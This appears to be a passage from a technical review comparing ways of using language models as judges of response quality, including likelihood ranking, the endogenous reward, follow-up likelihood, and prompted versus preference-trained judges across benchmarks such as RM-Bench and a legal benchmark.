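On the first two datasets, averaging brought the SFT model to between 52% and 53%, at most barely above chance for 1,000 pairs. The 23.4% on Stanford Human Preferences means that reversing each verdict would be right 77% of the time. That dataset consists of Reddit comments, and accuracy was probably so low because readers upvoted longer comments while the sum favoured shorter ones.

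Synthetic Instruct GPT-J is the exception, but it seems to be an easy dataset. GPT-2, a small pretrained model from 2019, scored 81.5% on it with averaging. Likelihood can apparently be used to rank two responses that differ greatly in quality, but this result is little evidence of how well it works for close comparisons.

Chen and colleagues also ranked sets of four responses from UltraFeedback, counting a ranking as correct only if the whole order matched the labels. A random order is correct 1 time in 24, or 4.2%. Tülu 2 SFT scored 2.9% with averaging and 1.3% with sums. Ties in the labels may have made an exact match harder, so these low scores do not by themselves mean that the model preferred bad responses.

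### Why DPO barely changes the ranking

When responses were ranked by likelihood, DPO changed Tülu 2's results by less than one point on all four datasets in the table. The pretrained Llama 2 7B, from which Tülu 2 was built, was also within one point of the SFT version when the scores were averages.

This does not mean that DPO taught the model nothing about preferences. DPO trains the ratio between the model's likelihood and that of a frozen reference copy, so a response can gain a lot of probability and still be less likely than its rival. Chen and colleagues derive what perfect training would achieve. If a share m of people prefer response A to response B, and c is the constant that DPO multiplies the log ratio by, then

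log [p(A) / p(B)] after training = log [p(A) / p(B)] before training + (1/c) × log [m / (1 − m)]

Suppose 80% of people prefer the long response in the example above, and c is 0.1. Perfect training adds 10 × log(0.8/0.2), or 13.9, to the log ratio of the long response's likelihood to the short one's. This raises the log ratio from −16.8 to −2.9. The trained model has learned the preference correctly but still assigns the short response a higher likelihood.

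On AlpacaFarm, perfect training would have given Tülu 2 DPO a ranking accuracy of at least 87% with averaging, compared with the 53% it achieved. How accurately a preference-trained model's likelihoods rank responses is therefore a poor estimate of how well the model could judge, and a small gap between SFT and DPO on this measure does not mean that preference training adds little. A fairer test of the DPO model would rank responses by the log ratio of its likelihood to that of its SFT checkpoint.

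Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on only the preferred responses, but this did not raise ranking accuracy much. They do not find this surprising, since the models never learned which responses were worse. Askell and colleagues found something similar in 2021, when models trained to imitate good responses ranked responses poorly on tasks where quality comes in degrees.

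### A reward derived from the model's own probabilities

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a much more favourable view of likelihood, arguing that every model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. Their derivation treats writing as a series of decisions, where the state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action a is the next token.

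In reinforcement learning, a soft Q-function Q(s, a) gives the total reward that a writer can expect after choosing token a and writing as well as possible from there, with a bonus for keeping the choices varied. The value of a state combines the Q-values of all possible next tokens:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The best policy under this definition chooses token a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). A language model uses the same formula to turn its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. Li and colleagues consider inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain examples of expert behaviour. They show that finding the best Q-function has the same objective as next-token prediction. The logits of a trained model are therefore a solution, and one can read them as Q-values.

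The inverse Bellman operator converts Q-values back into a reward for each token. It takes the Q-value of the chosen token and subtracts the value of the state that follows:

r(sₕ, aₕ) = Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ₊₁)

Since log p(aₕ | sₕ) = Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ), this is the same as

r(sₕ, aₕ) = log p(aₕ | sₕ) + V(sₕ) − V(sₕ₊₁)

When one adds up the rewards for a whole response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. The value after the last token is zero, which leaves

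total reward = log p(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

For example, suppose a response has two tokens with log probabilities of −0.5 and −1.0, and the state values are 5 before the first token, 7 before the second and 0 at the end. The first token's reward is −0.5 + 5 − 7 = −2.5, and the second's is −1.0 + 7 − 0 = 6. The rewards add up to 3.5, which is the response's log likelihood of −1.5 plus the prompt's value of 5.

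V(prompt) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cannot affect their ranking. In theory, ranking by endogenous reward is therefore identical to ranking by summed log probability, which scored 46.7% and 41.9% with Tülu 2 SFT on the first two datasets above. The derivation gives this method a new interpretation but cannot make it more accurate.

### The results on RM-Bench

Li and colleagues nevertheless report a high score on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can spot errors despite differences in style. They applied the endogenous reward and three prompting methods to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also listed published results for four models trained on preferences, the best two of which are included in the table.

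| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9% | 74.4% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
| Yes-probability | 70.7% | 65.3% | 57.8% | 64.6% |
| Direct comparison of two responses | 70.3% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 61.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 57.7% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 44.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |

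The endogenous reward's lead of 0.1 points over the best trained model is far smaller than the benchmark's margin of error, about 3 points, so the two are effectively tied. Its 5.6-point lead over the Yes-probability score is more substantial, but it comes entirely from the easy and normal comparisons. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, the Yes-probability score was 8.4 points more accurate and the endogenous reward was at chance, which suggests that style strongly affects the endogenous reward.

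The results also differ greatly by subject. The endogenous reward scored 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code. The chat score may be high partly because RM-Bench's wrong chat responses contain a small deliberate error, such as "entanglement" in place of "superposition". This puts an unlikely word in an otherwise predictable sentence, which likelihood is well suited to detecting. Mistakes that a model makes by itself may have high likelihood, which would make them harder to detect this way.

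Some of the prompted baselines look too low, probably because ties again counted as wrong. Scoring from 1 to 10 got 15.5% on code, and the Yes-probability score got 36.8%. Some averages are also inconsistent. For the trained models, the average over the four subjects equals the average over the three difficulty levels, but for the endogenous reward the two are 71.5% and 70.2%. For scores from 1 to 10 they are 40.9% and 53.1%, and neither matches the published 44.2%. The paper calls its experiments initial, and the exact margins deserve little weight.

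The endogenous reward had a smaller lead over direct comparison on Multifaceted-Bench, where each prompt comes with an instruction describing a particular user's preferences. The endogenous reward averaged 59.3% and direct comparison 56.9%.

### Where the theory and the experiment part ways

The version that Li and colleagues tested is not the one they derived. For RM-Bench they multiplied the reward of the token at position h by

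max(0.93^(h−1), 0.03)

The first token has a weight of 1, the tenth about 0.52, and every token from the 50th onwards 0.03. In a response of 200 tokens, the first 10 tokens carry 40% of the total weight and the first 49 carry 75%. The stated reason for giving earlier tokens more weight is that they influence later ones. They do when a model generates text, but the derivation already accounts for this by conditioning each token's probability on the preceding text.

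These weights reduce the length penalty. Applying them to the log probabilities in the earlier example gives the short response −7.6 and the long one −7.3, so the long response now wins, as it did with averaging. Part of the improvement over a plain sum could therefore come from the smaller length penalty. The paper gives no result without the weights, so we can't tell how much.

The weights also prevent the state values from cancelling. In the two-token example, giving the second token a weight of 0.93 leaves −0.07 × 7 = −0.49 in the total. The weighted ranking can therefore depend on the state values, which next-token training does not determine. Adding 10 to every logit at the second position would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but it would raise the state value there from 7 to 17 and change the leftover term to −1.19.

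The weights also differed between benchmarks. On Multifaceted-Bench, the factor was 0.95 with no minimum. Li and colleagues do not explain how they chose these settings. If they tried several on the test data, the published accuracies are too high.

Even the unweighted theory makes the strong assumption that an expert wrote the training text, choosing words in proportion to the exponential of the true reward. Under this theory, if people write one reply ten times as often as another, the common reply has a reward higher by log 10, or about 2.3. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the requirement as near-optimal expert demonstrations. Carefully chosen SFT answers might come close to that, but ordinary internet text, with its popular misconceptions and careless writing, does not.

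The guarantee is also weak for long responses. Li and colleagues prove that the model's predicted preference differs from the true one by at most

½ × (number of tokens) × (largest error in the log probability of any token)

For 200 tokens and a largest error of only 0.01, this limit is 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. Real models will often be off by much more than 0.01 on at least one token.

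Finally, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had preference training, so the reward found inside it may not come from next-token prediction. Tülu 2's near-identical results before and after DPO suggest that preference training may not matter much for plain likelihood. It could matter more for safety, because it affects when a model refuses, and a refusal is usually apparent from its first few words, which are weighted most heavily. Running the same code on the SFT and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 or Tülu 3 would show whether the reward depends on preference training.

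### Follow-up work on the endogenous reward

Later papers have extended the theory more than tested the method's accuracy. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) independently shows that SFT is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the state values cancel in the same way. It measures token rewards relative to a baseline. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof that logits can serve as Q-values and builds a training method on it. Both proofs still rely on the assumption about experts.

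*RMGAP*, a benchmark that includes the endogenous reward in its evaluation, comes closest to a replication. Its formula sums log probabilities with a discount factor of 0.93, no minimum weight and no state values, so the first 50 tokens of a long response make up 97% of the total weight. Because this tests discounted likelihood, even a good result would not confirm the derivation. No published study appears to have measured the endogenous reward on RM-Bench with an instruction-only model.

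In one experiment, Li and colleagues did use a model without preference training, but they used its endogenous reward to train it, not to judge response pairs. After this training, the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. This shows that the signal can be useful for training on maths. However, they did not compare it with another reward, so any training that made the model's answers more focused might have produced the same gain.

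In another experiment, they gave the model a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation) for one of four fields, such as business or entertainment, and ranked responses written for different fields. Each field's prompt gave the best accuracy on that field's data, ranging from 63% to 77%, while mismatched prompts sometimes scored as low as 30%. A user can therefore change what the method favours without asking the model for a verdict, although this again depended on a model with preference training.

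### Sensitivity to wording

Likelihood measures the probability of an exact sequence of words, but a preference judgment should depend mostly on what the words mean. Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on the right answer and 20% on a wrong one. If the right answer has 20 equally likely phrasings and the wrong answer has only one, each phrasing of the right answer gets 4% and the wrong answer gets 20%. Ranking by likelihood then puts the wrong answer first, even though the model gives the right answer four times as much total probability. Averaging over tokens does not reliably correct this.

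Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a related weakness in models trained on preferences. They compared explicit and implicit reward models built from the same language models and data. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the response. An implicit one, as in DPO, uses the log ratio of the trained model's likelihood for the response to the reference model's.

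In a simple test, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases with the same meaning, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit models scored about 2% because they ranked nearly all of the paraphrases the wrong way round.

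Their analysis suggests that this happens because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others that could have appeared in its place, including synonyms. Training a model to prefer "I agree" can thus reduce its score for "That's right". The explicit model avoids this because responses with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations.

The difference was smaller on ordinary data, and explicit models did not always do better. The table shows average accuracy over six released instruct models after training on UltraFeedback.

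| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| More UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on maths and code, so the method is not worse everywhere. Razin and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the gap. An implicit model learned to recognise a certain kind of route through a graph with 99% accuracy, though it could not produce a single correct one, so it did not need to write good answers to recognise them. Leaving out the reference model did not close the gap either, which makes the result more relevant to ranking by plain likelihood.

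All of these reward models learned from labelled pairs, so the results apply only by analogy to models without preference training. But the dependence on exact tokens comes from how the score is calculated, so it should affect those models too. The main conclusions for explicit reward models also held for reward models that use the probability of "Yes", which is a reason to prefer the Yes-probability score to response likelihood when both are available.

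### Scoring the user's next message

Another approach calculates the likelihood of the user's follow-up instead of the response itself. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) scores a response by how probable it is that the user would react with praise or with a complaint. After a good answer, "That makes perfect sense!" should become more likely and "That makes no sense!" less likely.

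The researchers wrote ten positive and ten negative reactions for each of three qualities: whether the assistant understood the user, whether it was engaging and whether it followed instructions. For each quality, the score is

average log probability of the positive reactions − average log probability of the negative reactions

The final score is the mean over the three qualities. For instance, the positive reactions to the warm reply about the presentation might average −9.0 and the negative ones −12.0, which gives a score of 3.0. If the blunt reply's averages are −9.5 and −11.5, it scores 2.0 and loses.

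This largely avoids the two problems with response likelihood. The same 60 reactions follow every response, so the response's length and wording no longer enter the sum directly. They can still influence the prediction if the model gives pleased reactions a higher probability after long answers.

The table shows average accuracy on eight preference datasets.

| Model | Response likelihood | Follow-up likelihood |
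|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 56.7% | 63.6% |

Llama's largest gains were on Preference Bench, from 49% to 75%, and on RewardBench's Chat Hard section, from 44% to 63%. It gained only about one point on two datasets. The four trained reward models and judges with results on all eight datasets averaged between 65.5% and 70.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 65.7% when prompted. ArmoRM, the strongest reward model in the study, averaged 76.3% on the seven datasets it had not trained on.

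Both halves of the score are necessary. Llama's accuracy fell to 57.5% when the score used only the negative reactions, and to 54.7% when it used only the positive ones. Some conversations probably make any comment from the user more likely, and subtracting one average from the other removes much of that effect.

Training on these labels improved one of the two models. Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.7% to 33.2% after DPO on pairs it had ranked by follow-up likelihood. The same procedure lowered Qwen2's win rate slightly, from 29.7% to 28.8%.

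Llama and Qwen had both received preference training, so these figures do not show how well an instruction-only model would do. The method may still work on such a model, because SFT and preference training mostly teach a model to write the assistant's answers, while the ability to predict a user's reaction may come from conversations in its pretraining text. If so, an SFT checkpoint should score nearly as well as the finished model. The public Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints would make this easy to test.

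## How accuracy compares with models trained on preferences

The accuracy gap depends on what a study compares. When Liu and colleagues prompted Tülu 2 with and without DPO in the same way, the two versions differed by 0 to 3 points. Most other studies compare a prompted judge with a version of the same model trained on labelled pairs to score or compare responses. These differences are usually larger, from about 3 points in law to more than 30 in mathematics, although training sometimes makes a judge worse. Nearly all the starting models in these studies already had preference training, so the results mostly show the effect of training a chat model as a judge.

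### An instruction-only model before and after judge training

The main exception is the Llama 2 70B model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024). Yuan and colleagues tested it against human rankings from the Open Assistant dataset, first after SFT on 3,200 instruction examples and then after each later training stage.

| Training | Pairwise accuracy | Whole ranking right | Kendall's correlation |
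|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 instruction examples | 65.1% | 10.1% | 0.233 |
| The same plus 1,630 evaluation examples | 78.7% | 13.1% | 0.253 |
| One round of DPO on pairs it labelled itself | 80.4% | 14.3% | 0.315 |
| A second round | 81.7% | 14.3% | 0.324 |

The instruction-only model is 15 points above the 50% expected by chance. Training on 1,630 evaluation examples closed most of the gap to the best version, and the self-training rounds added little. If each of the 541 test examples is one response, there are roughly 500 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. The gain from the evaluation examples is well outside that margin, but the gains from self-training are not.

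The chance level for pairwise accuracy is probably 50%, but this is inferred, because the paper does not say how it counted ties. The test instructions had 2.85 responses on average, so if the final model had ordered 81.7% of all pairs correctly, it would have got about half of the complete rankings right, but it got only 14.3%. Most likely, a tie makes a complete ranking count as wrong but is left out of the pairwise accuracy.

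The size of the first gain is also uncertain. Adding the evaluation examples raised Kendall's correlation by only 0.02, which would correspond to one percentage point of pairwise accuracy if there were no ties. But the judge became more useful in practice. The number of usable pairs it produced for DPO rose from 541 to 3,964 with the same number of prompts, because without the examples it often failed to follow the required format or gave nearly everything a 4. Training on the 541 pairs still improved the model's answers, but by much less than training on the 3,964.

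The wording of the prompt mattered more than the evaluation examples. With Yuan and colleagues' prompt, the judge adds up points for five qualities. With an earlier prompt, the judge chooses one of five described levels of quality. The instruction-only model's accuracy was 65.1% with the first prompt and 26.6% with the earlier one. Yuan and colleagues think the model could not break the choice of a level into smaller questions. That would explain random scores, but not the correlation of −0.16, which means the model tended to give worse responses higher scores.

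This is the cleanest comparison available, but human rankings helped select both sets of training examples, and the evaluation examples came from the same dataset as the test pairs. The 78.7% may therefore partly reflect exposure to these particular annotators' preferences. The comparison also covers only one model, which is far weaker than current ones.

### Other early measurements

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2023) tested another judge that was close to instruction-only, text-davinci-001. OpenAI had trained it by SFT on human-written answers and on model answers that labellers had given the top rating. For each Reddit post, the model wrote five revisions of a summary in response to a person's criticism, then picked the best one by its Yes-probability score. People ranked the revisions, and the researchers counted how often the model's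 pick beat a random one, so chance is 50%.

Five wordings of the question gave win rates between 50.0% and 58.0%. Averaging their scores gave 56.0%, with a standard error of 3 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Always picking the longest revision won 65.0% of the time. The model's picks were still somewhat useful, since people preferred them to the original summary 69.1% of the time, compared with 63.9% for a random revision. The study didn't include a trained judge on the same task, so it shows how weak an early judge was but not how much worse it was than a trained one.

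Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) compared prompted and trained judges in *Generative Reward Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training. They trained several judges on UltraFeedback and tested them on new pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench. For judges that reasoned in writing, they took the majority of 32 verdicts on each pair.

| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
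|---|---|---|
| Prompted, verdict only | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Trained by DPO on its own right and wrong judgments | 73.9% | 81.9% |

An ordinary reward model also scored 73% to 74% on UltraFeedback. The best training methods therefore added about 6 points over the prompted judge with reasoning, but more than 20 over the one without. The second comparison alone would make training look three times as valuable. On RewardBench the gain is 4 to 7 points, because the paper gives the prompted judge's accuracy as 75.2% in one place and 77.8% in another.

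The gap was much larger on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. The prompted judge scored 68.8%, the DPO-trained judge 90.2%, and the reward models about 94%. According to the paper's abstract, prompted judges are 9% to 36% worse than reward models on familiar data. These appear to be relative differences, since 94 is about 36% more than 68.8. In percentage points, the gaps are about 6 and 25.

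### Recent studies with a fixed starting model

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gaps. It tested the released instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Llama had preference training, but it is unknown whether the two Mistral models did. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model, either to a competition mathematics problem or a multiple-choice question from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 fields.

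The researchers trained the judges on written judgments from GPT-4o, sorted by whether the verdict was correct. SFT in this table means training a judge to imitate the correct judgments, not ordinary instruction tuning. DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect judgments. The test questions were new to the judges, and a pair of answers counted as correctly judged only if the verdict was right in both orders.

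| Judge | Subject | Prompted | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 40.9% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | Mathematics | 29.1% | 43.9% | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Mathematics | 38.0% | 47.7% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Knowledge | 25.7% | 34.9% | 45.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Knowledge | 36.3% | 44.0% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

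The small prompted judges scored little better than the 25% expected from independent coin flips. SFT and DPO together added 31 to 33 points in mathematics and 21 on the knowledge questions.

Position-consistent accuracy probably makes these gaps look larger than they would if each pair were judged in only one order. A judge that is right in both orders on 27.8% of pairs could be right in exactly one order on all the others, and its accuracy averaged over the two orders would then be 64%. Training that only reduced its position bias would raise the position-consistent score without making the judge better at finding errors. The published prompt also requires only a verdict in a fixed format, while the trained judges learned from GPT-4o's explanations. Some of their advantage may come from reasoning before the verdict, which made a large difference for the same Llama model in Mahan and colleagues'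 tests.

*Beyond Correctness*, a medical study from August 2026, found a much smaller gap. De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs in which a program had made one response worse. Two of the five tasks allow partly correct answers: extracting the details of a clinical trial from its abstract, and finding the values for a medical formula in a patient's notes. The other three use exam-style questions.

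In the SFT stage, the model learned to imitate judgments by Claude Opus 4.6 that matched the labels. In the reinforcement learning stage, it wrote its own judgments and earned a reward for each correct verdict. The researchers randomised the order of the responses and took a majority vote of three verdicts, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Task | As released | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL | Best large model, prompted |
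|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial details | 84% | 88% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Medical formulas | 65% | 71% | 57% | 75% | 80% |
| MedBullets exam questions | 69% | 72% | 63% | 73% | 94% |
| MedQA exam questions | 79% | 82% | 71% | 78% | 97% |
| PubMedQA research questions | 79% | 83% | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Average | 75% | 79% | 69% | 81% | 89% |

Training with both methods added 6 points on average. Reinforcement learning alone made the judge worse on every task, which de Oliveira and colleagues attribute to a lack of medical grounding before that stage. Unlike the Llama 2 model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the released model rarely gave an unreadable verdict. Such verdicts made up only about 2% of its errors, so the 6-point gain reflects better judgments rather than better formatting.

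On MedQA's exam questions, the fully trained judge was slightly worse than the released model, while a prompted large model scored 97%. Judging these answers requires medical knowledge, which a model cannot easily learn from preference labels because knowing which answer is better for one question helps little with the next. For such tasks, a larger model is likely to help more than preference data.

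*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports accuracy on general preferences. Its judge lists the differences between two responses, decides which ones matter and turns those into criteria before giving a verdict. On pairs from HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, a judge that was only prompted to follow these steps scored 68.2%. SFT on worked examples gave 74.5%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 77.7%. All three judges used the same format, but they may not have started from the same model. Some of the training data also came from HelpSteer3, which gave the two trained judges an advantage they would not have on unfamiliar pairs.

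### Large general models against specialised reward models

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) compared prompted general models with reward models and trained judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. Accuracy is the average over both orders of each pair, so chance is 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 86.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 83.7%. Fourteen general models beat the best specialised judge, which scored 78.3%.

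The labels may favour the large models somewhat. Where simple rules could not check an answer, a commercial language model scored it against criteria written by legal annotators. People then reviewed each pair and removed any whose label they disagreed with. A judge that resembles the scoring model could agree with its labels for reasons unrelated to legal quality. When people rechecked a small sample, they agreed with the labels 80% of the time, or 86% excluding ties, so Claude's score is already close to human agreement.

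On general benchmarks the order is less clear. Huang and colleagues note that reward models can come first on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, unlike on their own benchmark. The figures collected by Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of benchmark matters:

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Prompted | 84.0% | 65.5% |
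| ArmoRM, 8B | Reward model | 90.4% | 67.7% |
| RightDiff, 8B | Trained judge | 86.1% | 76.1% |

ArmoRM beats GPT-4o by almost 4 points on RewardBench but trails it by almost 5 on RM-Bench, where the wrong response is often more elaborate in style. Chen and colleagues describe their judge as better than leading commercial models, but the prompted models in their comparison all date from 2024. The legal results suggest that current prompted models would do considerably better.

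None of these results shows how well instruction tuning works by itself. Claude, GPT and Gemini models all had preference training, and most had reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks as well. They are also far larger than the 8B reward models they beat. Their lead combines the effects of size, pretraining data and every later training stage.

No published study appears to have compared a prompted SFT checkpoint, such as Tülu 3 8B SFT, with a reward model trained from it.

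### Large and small gaps within one benchmark

The legal benchmark is more informative about the gap when each specialised judge is compared only with the released model it came from. Huang and colleagues tested both for several judges whose names identify the original model.

| Starting model | Prompted | Specialised version | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 56.2% | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 71.4% | 15.2 |
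| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 65.8% | RM-R1 | 68.2% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.4% | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 70.9% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 78.1% | 2.5 |

The gaps are close to the margin of error for every model except the 3B one. If two judges disagree on 20% of 1,331 pairs, that margin is about 2.4 points. An older Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0%, no better than prompting Llama.

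Most of these specialised judges were trained on general preference data, and legal data might help more. To test this, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score answers to legal questions against reference answers, which gave them about 39,000 training pairs. They used the pairs to train a reward model and a judge that writes out its reasoning.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
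| Prompted | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Reward model, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Reward model, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Written judge, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Written judge, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| Prompted, with a reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |

Both reward models scored about 73%, a gain of 7 points for Qwen2.5 and a loss of nearly 3 for Qwen3. A likely reason for the loss is that most of the training pairs came from exams, while the benchmark also includes tasks such as drafting legal documents and analysing evidence. The reward model's inability to reason in writing does not explain the loss, because the prompted Qwen3 scored 76.6% with its reasoning turned off.

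Giving Qwen3 a reference answer helped more than any of the training. This is useful when correct answers are available, but a reference answer makes the task easier, so the comparison is not a fair test of judging ability.

Neither starting model had only instruction tuning. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct also had preference training, and Qwen3 8B was trained mostly to imitate larger Qwen3 models that had preference training, so it probably picked up much of what they had learned.

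### The main figures together

| Judge | Its training | Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy | Trained comparison | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | SFT, partly on top-rated answers | Choosing a revised summary | 50% | 56.0% | None | Scheurer and colleagues, March 2023 |
| Llama 2 70B | SFT on top-ranked answers | Open Assistant | 50%, if ties are left out | 65.1% | 78.7% to 81.7% | Yuan and colleagues, January 2024 |
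| Tülu 2 70B | SFT | Four datasets with human labels | 50% | 69.2% | 70.1% after DPO, also prompted | Liu and colleagues, 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Preference training | UltraFeedback | 50% | 67.8% | About 74% | Mahan and colleagues, October 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Preference training | UltraInteract | 50% | 68.8% | About 94% | Mahan and colleagues, October 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Preference training | Mathematics, both orders | 25% | 27.8% | 59.3% | Singh and colleagues, September 2025 |
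| Mistral Small 24B | Unknown | Mathematics, both orders | 25% | 38.0% | 71.1% | Singh and colleagues, September 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Preference training | Five medical tasks | 50% | 75% | 81% | de Oliveira and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Qwen3 8B | Imitation of preference-trained models | Legal questions | 50% | 75.7% | 79.0% | Huang and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Preference training | Legal questions | 50% | 86.9% | 78.3% (best specialised judge) | Huang and colleagues, October 2026 |

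Only the first three rows describe judges that were close to instruction-only, and none of them is recent. The two 70B models agreed with people on 65% to 69% of pairs, but they were tested on different datasets with different prompts.

### Model size and ability

More capable models judge more accurately when prompted, but this does not always narrow the gap between prompted models and models trained on preferences. On the legal benchmark, the gap was 15 points for a 3B model that could barely judge when prompted and 2 to 4 points for the 7B and 8B models. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics tests, the gap was 31 to 33 points for both the 8B and 24B models. The 24B model was 9 to 10 points more accurate than the 8B models when prompted and 10 to 12 points more accurate after training.

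The training data probably explains the difference. Singh and colleagues trained their judges on 70,000 pairs like the ones they were tested on, and even the better model learned something new from them. The Skywork reward models were trained on general preferences, so they were less useful to a model that already understood the legal questions.

Model size is only a rough guide to accuracy. Prompted Qwen3 4B scored 74.9% on the legal questions, compared with 67.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is twice as large. The smaller Qwen3 0.6B scored 55.4%. A recent small model may therefore be a better starting point than an older one with more parameters.

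### Subject and label quality

Accuracy gaps tend to be largest where answers are objectively right or wrong. Mahan and colleagues found a gap of 25 points on mathematics, code and logic, compared with 6 on general instructions. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap was 33 points on mathematics and 21 on knowledge questions, although mathematics had seven times as many training examples.

Part of this pattern comes from the labels. The highest accuracy a judge can reach is lower when labels record matters of taste, and the best trained judges reached only about 74% on UltraFeedback. The prompted judge scored 67.8%, which is 18 points above chance, or three-quarters of the best trained judges' 24-point margin. On UltraInteract, its margin over chance was less than half that of the reward models. A 6-point gap on noisy labels can therefore matter more than it looks, since there may be little more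 accuracy to gain.

Difficulty within a subject has less effect on the gain from training. De Oliveira and colleagues divided the pairs from their two partial-credit tasks into three groups by how similar the responses were in quality. Training with both methods added 7 points on the closest pairs and 11 on each of the other two groups.

### Distance from the training data

The advantage of a trained judge can disappear on unfamiliar material. After training on UltraInteract, Mahan and colleagues' ordinary reward model scored about 94% on new pairs from that dataset but below 50% on RewardBench's reasoning section. Prompted Llama, without this training, scored 76.6% on the same section. The judge trained by DPO on written judgments generalised better than the reward model, scoring 87.2% on reasoning, but on the rest of RewardBench it scored 75.0%, below the prompted model's 78.0%.

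Accuracy falls less when the training and test data differ less. Singh and colleagues also trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. With SFT and DPO, these judges were 4 to 8 points less accurate than judges trained on the stronger models' answers. Judges also did better on questions they had seen in training, even with new answers, by 6 points for the two 8B models and 10 for Mistral Small 24B. All of these trained judges still scored far above the prompted ones.

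## What the gap says about following instructions and scoring preferences

A judge without preference training can fall behind a trained one for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad extraction | The model can tell the responses apart, but the verdict doesn't show it | A different way of getting the verdict closes the gap |
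| Missing knowledge | The model can't tell which answer is correct | A reference answer closes the gap, and so does a more capable model |
| Unknown taste | The model doesn't know how the raters weigh, say, warmth against brevity | Stated criteria or labels from the same raters close the gap |
| Inconsistent standard | The model judges by different standards in different comparisons | Verdicts change with the order of the responses, and a fixed rubric helps |

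Several of these explanations can apply to the same judge. Bad extraction accounts for a large part of small models' errors, and missing knowledge accounts for most errors on hard questions. There is less evidence on taste, because nearly every judge in these studies had already had preference training.

### Information that the verdict leaves out

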